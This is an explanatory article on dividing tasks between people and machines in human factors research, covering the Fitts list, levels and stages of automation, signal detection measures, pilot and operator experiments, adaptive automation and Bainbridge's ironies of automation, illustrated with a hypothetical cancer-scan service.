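# Dividing a task between people and machines, and how well the two perform together

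## What are the ways to divide a task between a person and a machine?

Task partitioning, which engineers usually call function allocation, means deciding which parts of a task a person does and which a machine does. Designers of aircraft cockpits and nuclear control rooms have made these decisions for decades. More recently, hospitals have had to make them when using software to read scans, as have examination boards using software to mark essays and companies using one AI model to rate the output of another. Most of the research comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment.

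Dividing a task between people and machines involves choosing how to split the work as well as how much to automate. For example, a service might have to judge 10,000 chest scans for signs of lung cancer. (The service and its numbers are imaginary.) It employs radiologists and owns a program that reads images. Together they form an assessment pipeline, a sequence of steps in which people or machines turn items such as scans, essays or AI outputs into judgements. The service can divide the work in at least five ways.

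A person and a program could divide the work by stage. For each scan, a person or machine takes the image, picks out suspicious patches, decides whether the patient should come back, and sends the letter. The program might mark patches on all 10,000 scans and leave every decision to a radiologist.

Or the service could divide the work by item, which is known as routing. The program handles some scans alone, say the 7,000 it rates most likely to be healthy, and radiologists handle the other 3,000. This works well only if people can predict which kinds of scans the program will get wrong. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, argue that a weaker system with systematic failures is easier to deploy than a more accurate one with erratic failures. If the failures are erratic, the service must either have people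 review all 7,000 scans anyway or accept a risk it cannot estimate.

Division by time means taking turns. Airline pilots do this on every flight. They usually control both direction and height during take-off, may give height to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent (Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*). Engineers call this trading control, as opposed to sharing it, where person and machine work on the same function at once. Unlike the other divisions, trading requires someone to decide when control should move, and designers must settle who decides. In the scan service, the program might take over whenever the queue grows past a day's work. If the designers set criteria of this kind in advance, such as workload or falling performance, the result is adaptive automation. Driving researchers still disagree about whether trading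 or sharing copes better with the pitfalls of automation, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) sets out the debate.

In division by sub-task, the person and the machine each answer a different part of the question. For example, the program measures each nodule's size, while the radiologist judges whether its shape looks malignant. Unlike in division by stage, neither has to wait for the other. Driving is divided in the same way when the driver steers and the car maintains its speed.

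Finally, the task can be duplicated. The radiologist and the program both judge all 10,000 scans, and a rule settles their disagreements. This saves no labour compared with one radiologist reading everything, but each may catch some of what the other misses.

### The Fitts list and its critics

The oldest general advice on dividing work between people and machines comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. The report lists 11 abilities. People appeared to surpass the machines of the day in six of them, including detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines appeared to be better at the other five, which include responding quickly, doing repetitive work, reasoning deductively and doing many things at once.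 *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the full list.

Read literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Inagaki, using a classification by the engineer William Rouse, calls this comparison allocation and contrasts it with two cruder strategies. Under leftover allocation, designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Under economic allocation, a function stays with a person if automating it would cost more than the person's wages. Both of these strategies ignore what the work is like for the person doing it and for those working with them. Comparison allocation at least considers human abilities, but it treats them as constant. A radiologist who outperforms a program early in a long shift may not do so by the end.

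Jordan made a more basic objection in 1963, in an article that de Winter and Dodou quote. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine. Once the description is exact enough, an engineer can build a machine to do the work, and the design no longer needs the person. Jordan thought every version of the list had its facts right, but that it was a mistake to use them to judge whether people or machines were better. Jordan saw the two as complementary rather than comparable, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. A radiologist may be worse than the program at finding small nodules and still be useful, because a radiologist can notice that the scan belongs to a different patient.

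Fitts came to share some of these doubts. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list at all, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou argue that people still use the list because it works as a scientific theory that predicts which functions designers will automate. They judge it against six criteria for theories: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. On their account, the list rests on sensible assumptions, fits what psychologists knew about human limits, and is short and easy for anyone to understand. It also matches what happened in aviation, robotics and driving, where machines took over routine work and people kept diagnosis and planning, and it covers both mental and physical functions across several decades. Rival theories tend to fail at least one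 of the criteria. Detailed mathematical models apply only to narrow settings, and designers cannot use theories of complementarity to decide whether to automate a given function.

In other words, the list is popular because it is simple and roughly true of what engineers do. But a theory can correctly predict what engineers automate without showing that the resulting systems work well, and de Winter and Dodou say explicitly that they do not intend the list as a guide to engineering decisions.

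Some of the entries are also out of date. The 1951 report noted that nobody had yet built a machine that could reason inductively, and warned that the abilities of later machines could not be foreseen. If the scan service followed the list today, it would reserve the perception of patterns for the radiologist, even though that is the program's purpose.

Prunty and colleagues keep the comparison but replace the fixed list with measurements. They define 18 cognitive capabilities, such as working memory, and profile an AI system by inferring its level of each from its results on test items whose demands they graded from 0 to 5. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each capability matters in their work. A suitability score combines the profile with these ratings, so scoring a new model requires only a new profile. Across the six AI systems they profiled, levels varied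 more between capabilities than between model families, so it matters a great deal which part of a job an AI system gets. The scores reflect how strong a system is in the capabilities that matter most, but not whether it is strong enough. The team therefore recommends using them to choose what to pilot, and says a pilot is still needed.

Dekker and Woods (2002) reject "who does what" lists altogether. They argue that automation transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. If so, the human column of any such list stops being accurate once people start working with the machine, and better measurement does not solve that problem. They would rather ask how to make people and automation get along together.

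Human factors researchers have not settled how to divide tasks between people and machines. In 1997 they formally debated whether anyone can ever allocate functions rationally, and Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues (1998) summarise the debate in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done*. Engineers who developed an allocation method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the problem "intractable" and found that it gets worse as systems grow more complex. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, saw little progress in more than 60 years. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, continues the search for methods suited to modern technology and still uses the Fitts list as one of its starting points.

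### Levels and stages of automation

The Fitts list assigns each function wholly to one side, but a program can also suggest a decision, or make one that a person may overrule. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, where an operator on the surface and a computer on board have to divide authority. They described the possible divisions as a scale of ten levels. The table applies a later, simplified version of the scale, which Inagaki reproduces, to one decision in the scan service.

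| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The radiologist decides alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The program lists discharge, repeat scan, recall and biopsy |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists repeat scan and recall |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests recall |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the recall letter once the radiologist agrees |
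| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It sends the letter after an hour unless the radiologist stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the letter and notifies the radiologist |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | It sends the letter, and the radiologist can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to inform the person | It sends the letter and reports only the cases that it selects |
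| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | It sends the letter, and no radiologist has a say |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks. If the radiologist is busy and does nothing, the letter goes out at level 6 but not at level 5.

The middle levels are attractive partly because they may keep the person involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) explored them partly as a way to preserve situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening in the system and what will happen next.

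A single scale cannot fully describe a system that is highly automatic in one respect and hardly at all in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore distinguish four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. The first is gathering information, which in the scan service might mean a scanner that adjusts itself and holds back blurred images. Such filtering can delay even urgent warnings. Inagaki explains that if an engine catches fire during an airliner's take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, because giving operators every piece of information at once can cause trouble.

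The second stage is analysing the information, as when the program outlines a nodule and estimates the probability of cancer. The third is choosing an action, where the program might recommend recall. The collision-avoidance system in airliners works at this stage when it instructs pilots to climb. It is at level 4 because pilots may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. The fourth stage is carrying out the action, which for the service means sending the letter and booking the appointment. A cautious service might automate the first two stages almost completely, accept suggestions at the third and leave the fourth to its staff. Researchers call the overall amount of automation the degree of automation, which is higher when later stages are automated or the machine has more authority within a stage.

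Leaving the last stage to people is not always the safe choice. Inagaki gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, the pilots began to climb immediately, but they did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. The accident shows that a system can fail at the step left to people even when the warning works and the crew obeys it, though a single accident cannot show how much action to automate in general.

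### Hits, misses and false alarms

The service can compare these arrangements by scoring them with signal detection theory. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for radio receivers, and psychologists soon applied it to people. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that the same measures work for a person, a machine or the two together.

In its standard form, the theory treats every item as either signal (here, cancer) or noise (no cancer), and every judgement as yes or no. That gives four outcomes. A hit is a yes to a signal and a miss is a no to a signal. A false alarm is a yes to noise, and a correct rejection is a no to noise. Prevalence is the share of items that contain what the judge is looking for. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 patients have cancer, a prevalence of 1%, and that the same radiologist could read the scans in either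 of two moods:

| Outcome | Quick to recall | Slow to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 56 |
| Misses | 20 | 44 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Correct rejections | 9,405 | 9,801 |

The radiologist is no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue in one column than in the other. What differs is the criterion, meaning how much evidence the judge needs before saying "signal". Sensitivity is how well the judge tells signal from noise, whatever the criterion. Its usual measure is

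$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the first column the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5% (495 of 9,900 healthy patients), so *d′* is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. In the second the rates are 56% and 1%, and *d′* is again about 2.5. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which does depend on the criterion.) The distinction matters when a service introduces a program and its hit rate rises. The readers may have become better at seeing cancer, or they may just have become readier to recall people, which the service could have achieved by asking them to.

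A positive reading is more likely to be correct when the disease is more common. In the first column, the radiologist recalls 575 patients, of whom 80, or about one in seven, have cancer. If prevalence were 10% and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, there would be 800 hits and 450 false alarms, so nearly two in three recalled patients would have cancer. Low prevalence also makes accuracy a poor measure of performance. A program that called every scan healthy would be right 99% of the time, compared with about 95% for the radiologist in the first column, but it would miss every cancer.

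Items often fall somewhere between signal and non-signal, although everything above assumes that each is one or the other. US rules define a conflict between two aircraft as a separation of less than 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, at least at lower altitudes. But Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock note that a controller may treat 8 miles as urgent when many aircraft are climbing and descending, and be untroubled by 6 miles in level flight. They propose treating each item as a signal to some degree between 0 and 1, and letting the response vary in the same way. This approach seems to suit essays and chatbot answers better than a two-way split, since they are rarely just good or bad.

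### Whose performance counts

Joint performance is how well the person and the machine do together, measured on the final result. Neither party's own score determines it. Suppose a radiologist alone finds 80 of 100 cancers and a program alone finds 85. If the screening service recalls every patient flagged by either, it will find between 85 and 100 of the cancers, depending on how many both miss. If it recalls only patients flagged by both, it will find between 65 and 80. These figures assume that the radiologist reads as carefully with the program as without it, which may not be true.

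Joint performance also depends on whether the machine is working. Routine performance is joint performance while the machine works as intended, and failure performance is joint performance when the machine errs or stops and the person must notice or take over. Suppose one clinic buys a new scanner, and the program begins to read cancers on its scans as healthy tissue. If the service divides by item, those scans go into the 7,000 that no radiologist sees, and the error may stay hidden until patients fall ill. With duplication, the radiologists' readings for that clinic's patients would start to differ from the program's, and somebody would probably ask why. Division by stage falls in between, because a radiologist looks at every scan, but the program has left the missed cancers unmarked.

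The 1951 report had already raised this problem, though few of the people who cite its list mention it. As de Winter and Dodou point out, the report urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. According to the report, a controller could not decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand, and a pilot who relied too heavily on the autopilot might lose some skill in flying by hand.

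## What happens to the rest of a person's work when one part is automated?

When a machine takes over part of a job, somebody usually has to watch it. A pilot who engages the autopilot stops steering and starts checking that it steers properly. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy, point out that this complicates research. Psychologists who study multitasking often compare people who do two tasks with people who do one and ignore the other. But a pilot cannot ignore an automated task, so a fair test of automation has to include the work of supervising it.

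In their own test, 24 people who were not pilots used a desktop flight simulation. They had to hold a drifting symbol in the centre of a window with a joystick (tracking), watch gauges for abnormal readings, and pump fuel between tanks, all at once. Most did all three by hand for ten minutes, gave one task to the computer for ten minutes, and then took it back for ten more. They repeated this sequence four times. A shorter report with the same title (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more figures for what appears to be the same experiment. People tracked more accurately when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and they caught more abnormal readings when it handled the tracking or the fuel. These gains shrank with practice, and in the later sessions they were generally too small to be statistically significant.

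The researchers also had the automation make small slips, and sometimes asked people afterwards how many they had seen. People reported 50% of the slips in tracking, 40% in gauge-watching and 25% in fuel management. So automating one task freed some attention for the others, but partly because people supervised the automated task rather loosely.

### Twelve pilots and three tasks

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, studied a smaller change, in which the computer takes over the last step of a single task. Twelve pilots, whose flying experience ranged from just under 100 hours to 5,500 hours, flew a single-seat simulator. They followed a path drawn on the screen (tracking), reset any of five lights and four gauges that became abnormal (monitoring), and searched the ground for targets (targeting). Each target was a cube, a sphere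 or a pyramid, and the pilot had to identify it, select the weapon that would destroy it, and fire.

The pilots always did the tracking and monitoring by hand, and only the targeting changed. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and selected a weapon, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Under full automation, the computer also fired. Each pilot flew three four-minute manual trials, alternating with two six-minute automated trials. Hancock varied which form of automation came first.

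Hancock warned the pilots that they would have to say afterwards how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, so that they wouldn't forget about the targets under full automation. In both automated trials, the computer selected the wrong weapon for the last target.

| Measure | Manual targeting | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | Highest | In between | Lowest |
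| Time to respond to a light or gauge | No significant difference from either | 3.28 seconds | 3.81 seconds |
| Targeting accuracy | Near perfect | Near perfect | No pilot performance to measure |
| Workload, as rated by the pilots | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The pilots tracked best under full automation, when the computer fired the weapons. But they took about 16% longer to respond to the lights and gauges than when they fired the weapons themselves. Hancock had expected full automation to help most with both remaining tasks, since it left the pilots with the least to do.

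The paper's text gives a mean tracking error of 1.19 for all manual trials and 1.37 for all automated ones, which would mean the pilots were more accurate without automation. Its chart, abstract and discussion all show the opposite. Somebody may have swapped the two numbers, but until that is clear, it would be unwise to quote a size for the tracking benefit.

Hancock attributes the slower responses to where the pilots had to look. The flight path and the ground were in the middle of the view, while the lights and gauges were at the upper left. Under partial automation, no weapon fired without the pilot's consent, so a pilot could look away from the targets without risk. Under full automation, the computer might fire while the pilot was looking elsewhere, and the pilot still felt responsible for the result. So the pilots kept watching the middle of the view and noticed the lights later. This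 would also fit the better tracking, since the flight path was in the middle too. In the scan service, a radiologist responsible for recall letters that a program sends automatically might keep checking them and fall behind on something else.

This is plausible, but Hancock did not record where the pilots looked. The same reasoning also led him to predict a higher workload under full automation, which the pilots' ratings of time pressure, stress and mental effort did not show. He suggests that the automated trials may have felt as demanding as the manual ones because they lasted two minutes longer. That might explain why automation did not lower the ratings, but not why full and partial automation received similar ones, because those trials were equally long. He also suggests that experienced pilots found all the conditions easy, which would explain both results.

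The slower responses may also have a simpler explanation. The pilots had to count the computer's successes only under full automation, because they would be asked for the number at the end. Counting takes some attention and requires looking at the targets, so it may have slowed them down.

### Should a person keep the final decision?

Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release and, more generally, that people should directly control the most critical parts of a task. He bases this on the measured performance, which supports it only weakly. Pilots were 0.53 seconds faster at monitoring with partial automation than with full automation. The *t*-value Hancock reports implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 1.04 seconds, so the true advantage could be close to nothing. And because neither form of automation differed significantly from manual targeting, it is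 unclear whether keeping control of weapon release made pilots faster or losing it made them slower.

Tracking, which pilots treat as their most important task, was better when the computer fired. A designer who cared mainly about accurate flying would therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. Hancock acknowledges that somebody has to decide how much tracking error a given number of milliseconds in monitoring is worth, and that the answer depends on the operation.

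The experiment is even less informative about the decision to fire. Targets appeared about once a minute, and pilots handled nearly all of them correctly with or without help, so a ceiling effect left little room for a better arrangement to improve their scores. Under full automation, pilots made no firing decisions to compare. Their answers to the final question were almost all correct, and a pilot failed to report the computer's wrong choice only once. But a pilot who notices the wrong weapon after the computer has fired it cannot call it back. That is a good reason, independent of the half second of monitoring time, to leave firing to a person when mistakes are irreversible.

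The trials were also short. People who watch a machine for hours may become complacent, checking it less than its error rate warrants. The pilots had little chance to become complacent because they watched for only six minutes and knew they would be asked a question at the end. Hancock warns that the short trials and fairly frequent targets may have hidden such effects.

Still, the experiment gives designers a reason to test more than the task they automate. Partial and full automation differed only in who took the last step of the targeting task, yet the pilots' performance changed on two other tasks, which they did by hand in both cases. If the scan service let its program send letters, it would need to check whether the right patients received them and whether its radiologists still read scans as well as before.

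### When people and machines plan together

A machine can also make work harder by helping with a step that the person is still doing. Endsley and Kaber found this in the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes the task. Thirty students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a display at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for those that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

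The researchers divided the task into four functions: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They then defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the student, the computer or both. Five of the levels are enough to show the main results. (In all of these except manual control, the student and the computer shared the monitoring.)

| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out | Result |
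|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Student | Student | Student | Most boxes missed |
| Batch processing | Student | Student | Computer | Many boxes dealt with, but slow recovery from failures |
| Decision support | Both | Student | Computer | Fewer boxes dealt with than in batch processing |
| Rigid system | Computer | Student | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Among the fewest boxes missed, but slow recovery from failures |

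Batch processing, decision support and the rigid system differ only in who generates the options. Across the levels, performance was significantly worse when students and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Kaber and Endsley suspect that the planning role overloaded the students. A student who shares the planning has to think of a strategy, read the computer's suggestions and compare them while the boxes keep moving.

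Joint planning reduced the amount of work the students did, but it did not always lead them to miss more boxes. Automated decision making, which also involved joint planning, was one of the two best levels for avoiding missed boxes. A service with a long queue of scans and one mainly worried about missing a cancer could reasonably draw different conclusions from this. The students were also playing an unfamiliar game in ten-minute trials, whereas a radiologist who can take a few extra minutes over a difficult scan may have time to use a second set of suggestions.

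The researchers also froze the simulation at random moments and questioned the students about it. The students better understood which boxes mattered most, and how far they had got, at levels of automation where the computer made or shared in the selection. This result goes against a common assumption about situation awareness, that people understand a situation best when they make the decisions themselves. Kaber and Endsley think choosing used up time the students needed for looking.

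Automation that helped students carry out their choice improved performance most while everything worked. To simulate failures, the researchers made students take full manual control at random moments for a minute at a time. Students who had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process took longer to recover, apparently because they were thinking about upcoming boxes and paying less attention to the current ones. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three aids in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* and also found problems when people returned to manual control after using the most highly automated one. A later meta-analysis of many experiments examined this trade-off between performance in normal operation and performance when automation fails.

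### Giving the task back

One possible remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time, even when nothing is wrong. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while the computer monitored the engine instruments, and they had to notice when the computer missed a fault. All the groups were bad at this for the first 40 minutes.

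In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine instruments from the computer for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had monitored poorly did so. The comparison groups left the instruments to the computer throughout. After the computer resumed control, the first two groups detected significantly more of its failures than they had before.

This is encouraging because the manual work took only ten minutes. The benefit appeared within the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment, so it is unclear how often a person would need such a spell over a whole working day. It is also unclear why the spell helped. People may have relearned what a fault looks like, or the change of task may just have made them more alert. In the scan service, radiologists should read some scans without the program if they need to relearn, but any change of task might do if they need to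 become more alert.

The experiment is an example of adaptive allocation, which is another name for the adaptive automation that came up earlier under division by time. The basic idea is to give the machine more when the person has too much to do, and the person more when there is too little. The hard part is knowing when to switch. The 1991 Navy report describes four kinds of trigger:

- **Critical events.** The system takes over a task when, say, the number of targets on a radar screen passes a limit. This is simple, but the pilot may be coping perfectly well.
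- **Measured performance.** The system steps in when the person starts to do badly. By then the help may be late, and in a highly automated job the person does so little that there is hardly any performance to measure.
- **Physiological signals.** Sensors can follow a person continuously, including when the person is doing nothing visible. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report, list heart rate and pupil size among the candidates, but note that such signals are noisy and differ from one person to another.
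- **Models.** Designers calculate in advance when a person will have too much to do. This needs no sensors, but it is only as good as the theory behind the model.

A newer approach is to predict how well a person would cope if the automation failed now. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, examined whether workload, fatigue and trust could predict this in simulated air traffic control. If the predictions were good enough, a system could return work to a controller before the controller became too disengaged to do it well.

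### What a handover costs

When a person takes over from a machine, they have to find out what has been going on. Kaber and Endsley recount how a Boeing 747 gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the pilots did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer cope, they had to take over with little knowledge of the problem, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it.

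Adaptive allocation increases the number of handovers, and one handover can trigger another. For example, a system may take over a task when the pilot is overloaded, then return it when the load falls. Resuming the task is hard work, which can overload the pilot again and cause the system to take the task back. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, tested how such rapid switching affects people. Six pilots did a tracking task that alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, while they monitored instruments and managed fuel by hand.

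The pilots tracked more accurately with 15-second periods than with 60-second ones, although the researchers had expected the fastest switching to be the most disruptive. The pilots also tended to report more mental effort and time pressure with the 15-second periods, but these differences fell just short of statistical significance.

In a second analysis, tracking in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control was equally accurate whatever the length of the cycle. The extra errors in the longer cycles must therefore have come later in each manual period, as the pilots' performance slipped. With 15-second periods, the computer took over before that could happen. The advantage of the short cycles may therefore have come from frequent rests rather than from the rapid switching itself.

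In those first 15 seconds, the pilots also tended to manage fuel less well when the tracking was difficult, though this effect did not appear in the average over the whole trial. Taking back one task may therefore also briefly impair performance on another. Of the five pilots who completed a questionnaire afterwards, three said they could not track at their best immediately after a handover. Scallen and colleagues recommend a minimum time between switches of the same task. This is a sensible precaution, but it is not proven, because the study had so few pilots and error scores were best with the shortest cycle.

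In the Navy experiment, the 24 non-pilots did not perform significantly worse after taking a task back. But the experiment compared averages over ten-minute blocks, which a few bad seconds at the start would hardly change. In flying or driving, a few seconds can be enough for an accident. When a radiologist takes over a queue of scans from a program, the scans can wait. The more likely problem there is the time it takes to work out which cases the program has dealt with and how.

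Who decides on the handover also seems to matter. Vogl and colleagues had 24 Army aviators do four simultaneous tasks on a desktop simulator, which calculated their workload from the tasks in progress. When the load became too high, the system either offered to take over a task or took it over automatically. When the aviators could choose, they understood the situation better across handovers and relied on the automation more appropriately, with less needless checking of tasks it was already doing. Displays that explained what the automation was doing and why gave the aviators more to read, as the boxes did for the students, and increased their workload.

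A person who is overwhelmed or unconscious may not answer a system that asks permission to take over, so some researchers defend forced takeovers as a safety net. A designer could combine the two by having the system announce a takeover and go ahead unless the person objects in time, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Vogl and colleagues compared only asking permission and forced takeovers, so their results don't show how much of the benefit of choosing would remain in the combined design.

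## What does more automation gain in normal running, and what does it cost when the machine fails?

Designers of adaptive automation can plan when a person takes a task back, but not when a machine will break down. When it does, the person may have done little for months except watch it. In *Ironies of Automation*, which deals mainly with process plants such as nuclear power stations, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this position is so difficult.

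Strauch's 2017 tribute to Bainbridge's paper, which shares its main title, *Ironies of Automation*, describes the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Investigators had found that operator errors helped cause the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems. Bainbridge argued that removing people from most of the work would make the rest of it harder.

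### Bainbridge's argument

Leftover allocation, which means automating every task possible and leaving operators the rest, appeals to designers who think operators are unreliable. Designers don't choose the remaining tasks to suit people's abilities, and those tasks may not add up to a sensible job.

One of the tasks automation leaves to people is taking over when it fails. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may therefore control it like a novice. If a reading starts to swing, the operator will also find it hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction.

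Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have that experience.

People also need time to get a feel for a situation before they take over, as the 1951 report had noted of air traffic controllers. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but a sudden breakdown leaves no time for it. A breakdown also usually means that something unusual is happening, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, and the automation has made both less likely.

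The other task left to the operator is watching for failures. People's attention slips within about half an hour when little happens, and Bainbridge also saw a logical problem. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot check each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

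This last point is strongest when checking an answer takes as much work as finding it. In the scan service, a radiologist may see at once that a patch the program marked is only a blood vessel, but has to read a whole scan to check that the program was right to leave it unmarked.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a fault develops. If stopping the process is cheap and simple, the machine should stop it automatically. If a fault develops over several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it develops within seconds, the process needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge thought that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. For faults that develop at speeds between these two, operators can practise a few responses on a simulator until they are automatic, which gives them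 time to think.

Machine failures should also be obvious to the operator. An automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it, as the autopilot did on a Boeing 747 that lost engine power over the Pacific.

Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by having them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy later had some success with a similar idea, returning a monitoring task to people for ten minutes. Simulators are the alternative, but nobody can program one with an unforeseen fault. Written procedures cannot cover such faults either. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the criticism to their own field, arguing that its usual solutions, including training and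 procedures, can also make problems bigger.

Bainbridge also thought that skill mattered to the operators themselves. At one automated plant, operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were there to stop them. A monitoring job is boring but carries heavy responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to acquire the skills they need to meet it. Plants whose automation hardly ever fails may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice.

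Bainbridge did not test the argument in *Ironies of Automation* with an experiment, but Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of it in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. People are "out of the loop" when they no longer take an active part in controlling a system. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and then made it fail. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

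Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including lapses of attention and changes in feedback. They thought that, most likely, people had switched from working out the situation to passively taking in the program's answer. If so, more alarms would not solve the problem, because an alarm can alert people to a failure without giving them the understanding they would have gained by doing the work.

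### Combining eighteen experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues defend a broader test of the same idea, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). Three of the four had published the meta-analysis with another researcher. They expected more automation to improve performance while the automation worked and to worsen performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

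The experiments measured different things, from the speed of finding faults to the accuracy of decisions, and few reported effect sizes that the analysts could combine. The analysts therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by performance. Conditions that did not differ significantly in performance received the same performance rank. The analysts then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings. It is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation, −1 if it worsens with every step, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

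Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people do significantly better with the most automated one but equally well with the other two. Tau compares the aids in pairs. In two of the three pairs people do better with the more automated aid, and the third pair is a tie, so tau is 0.82 after a correction for the tie. It would be 0.82 whether the most automated aid saved half a second or half an hour. Tau therefore measures how consistently performance rises or falls with automation, not how much it changes.

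The analysts averaged tau across the experiments for each measure:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The routine benefit is the most secure of these results. Only one of the 16 experiments found that performance got worse with more automation.

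It is less certain that more automation makes people perform worse when the machine fails. In five of the nine experiments on returning to manual control, people did worse after using more automation. Three showed little or no relationship, and in one people did better. The analysts used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in one direction. This is defensible because they had predicted the direction, but with the more usual two-tailed tests, neither the manual control result nor the situation awareness result would have been significant at the 5% level.

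The figure for situation awareness also combines different measures. Some experimenters asked people about the state of the system, while others counted mistakes, such as following wrong advice, which the analysts took as signs of poor awareness. Two experiments, including Endsley and Kaber's with coloured boxes, instead found better awareness at higher degrees of automation.

The analysts then looked at six experiments in which one aid only analysed information and another also chose an action. The trade-off looked much sharper here, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual control. They concluded that people are far more vulnerable to failures once a machine chooses for them, perhaps because people remember a situation better when they have had to decide how to respond.

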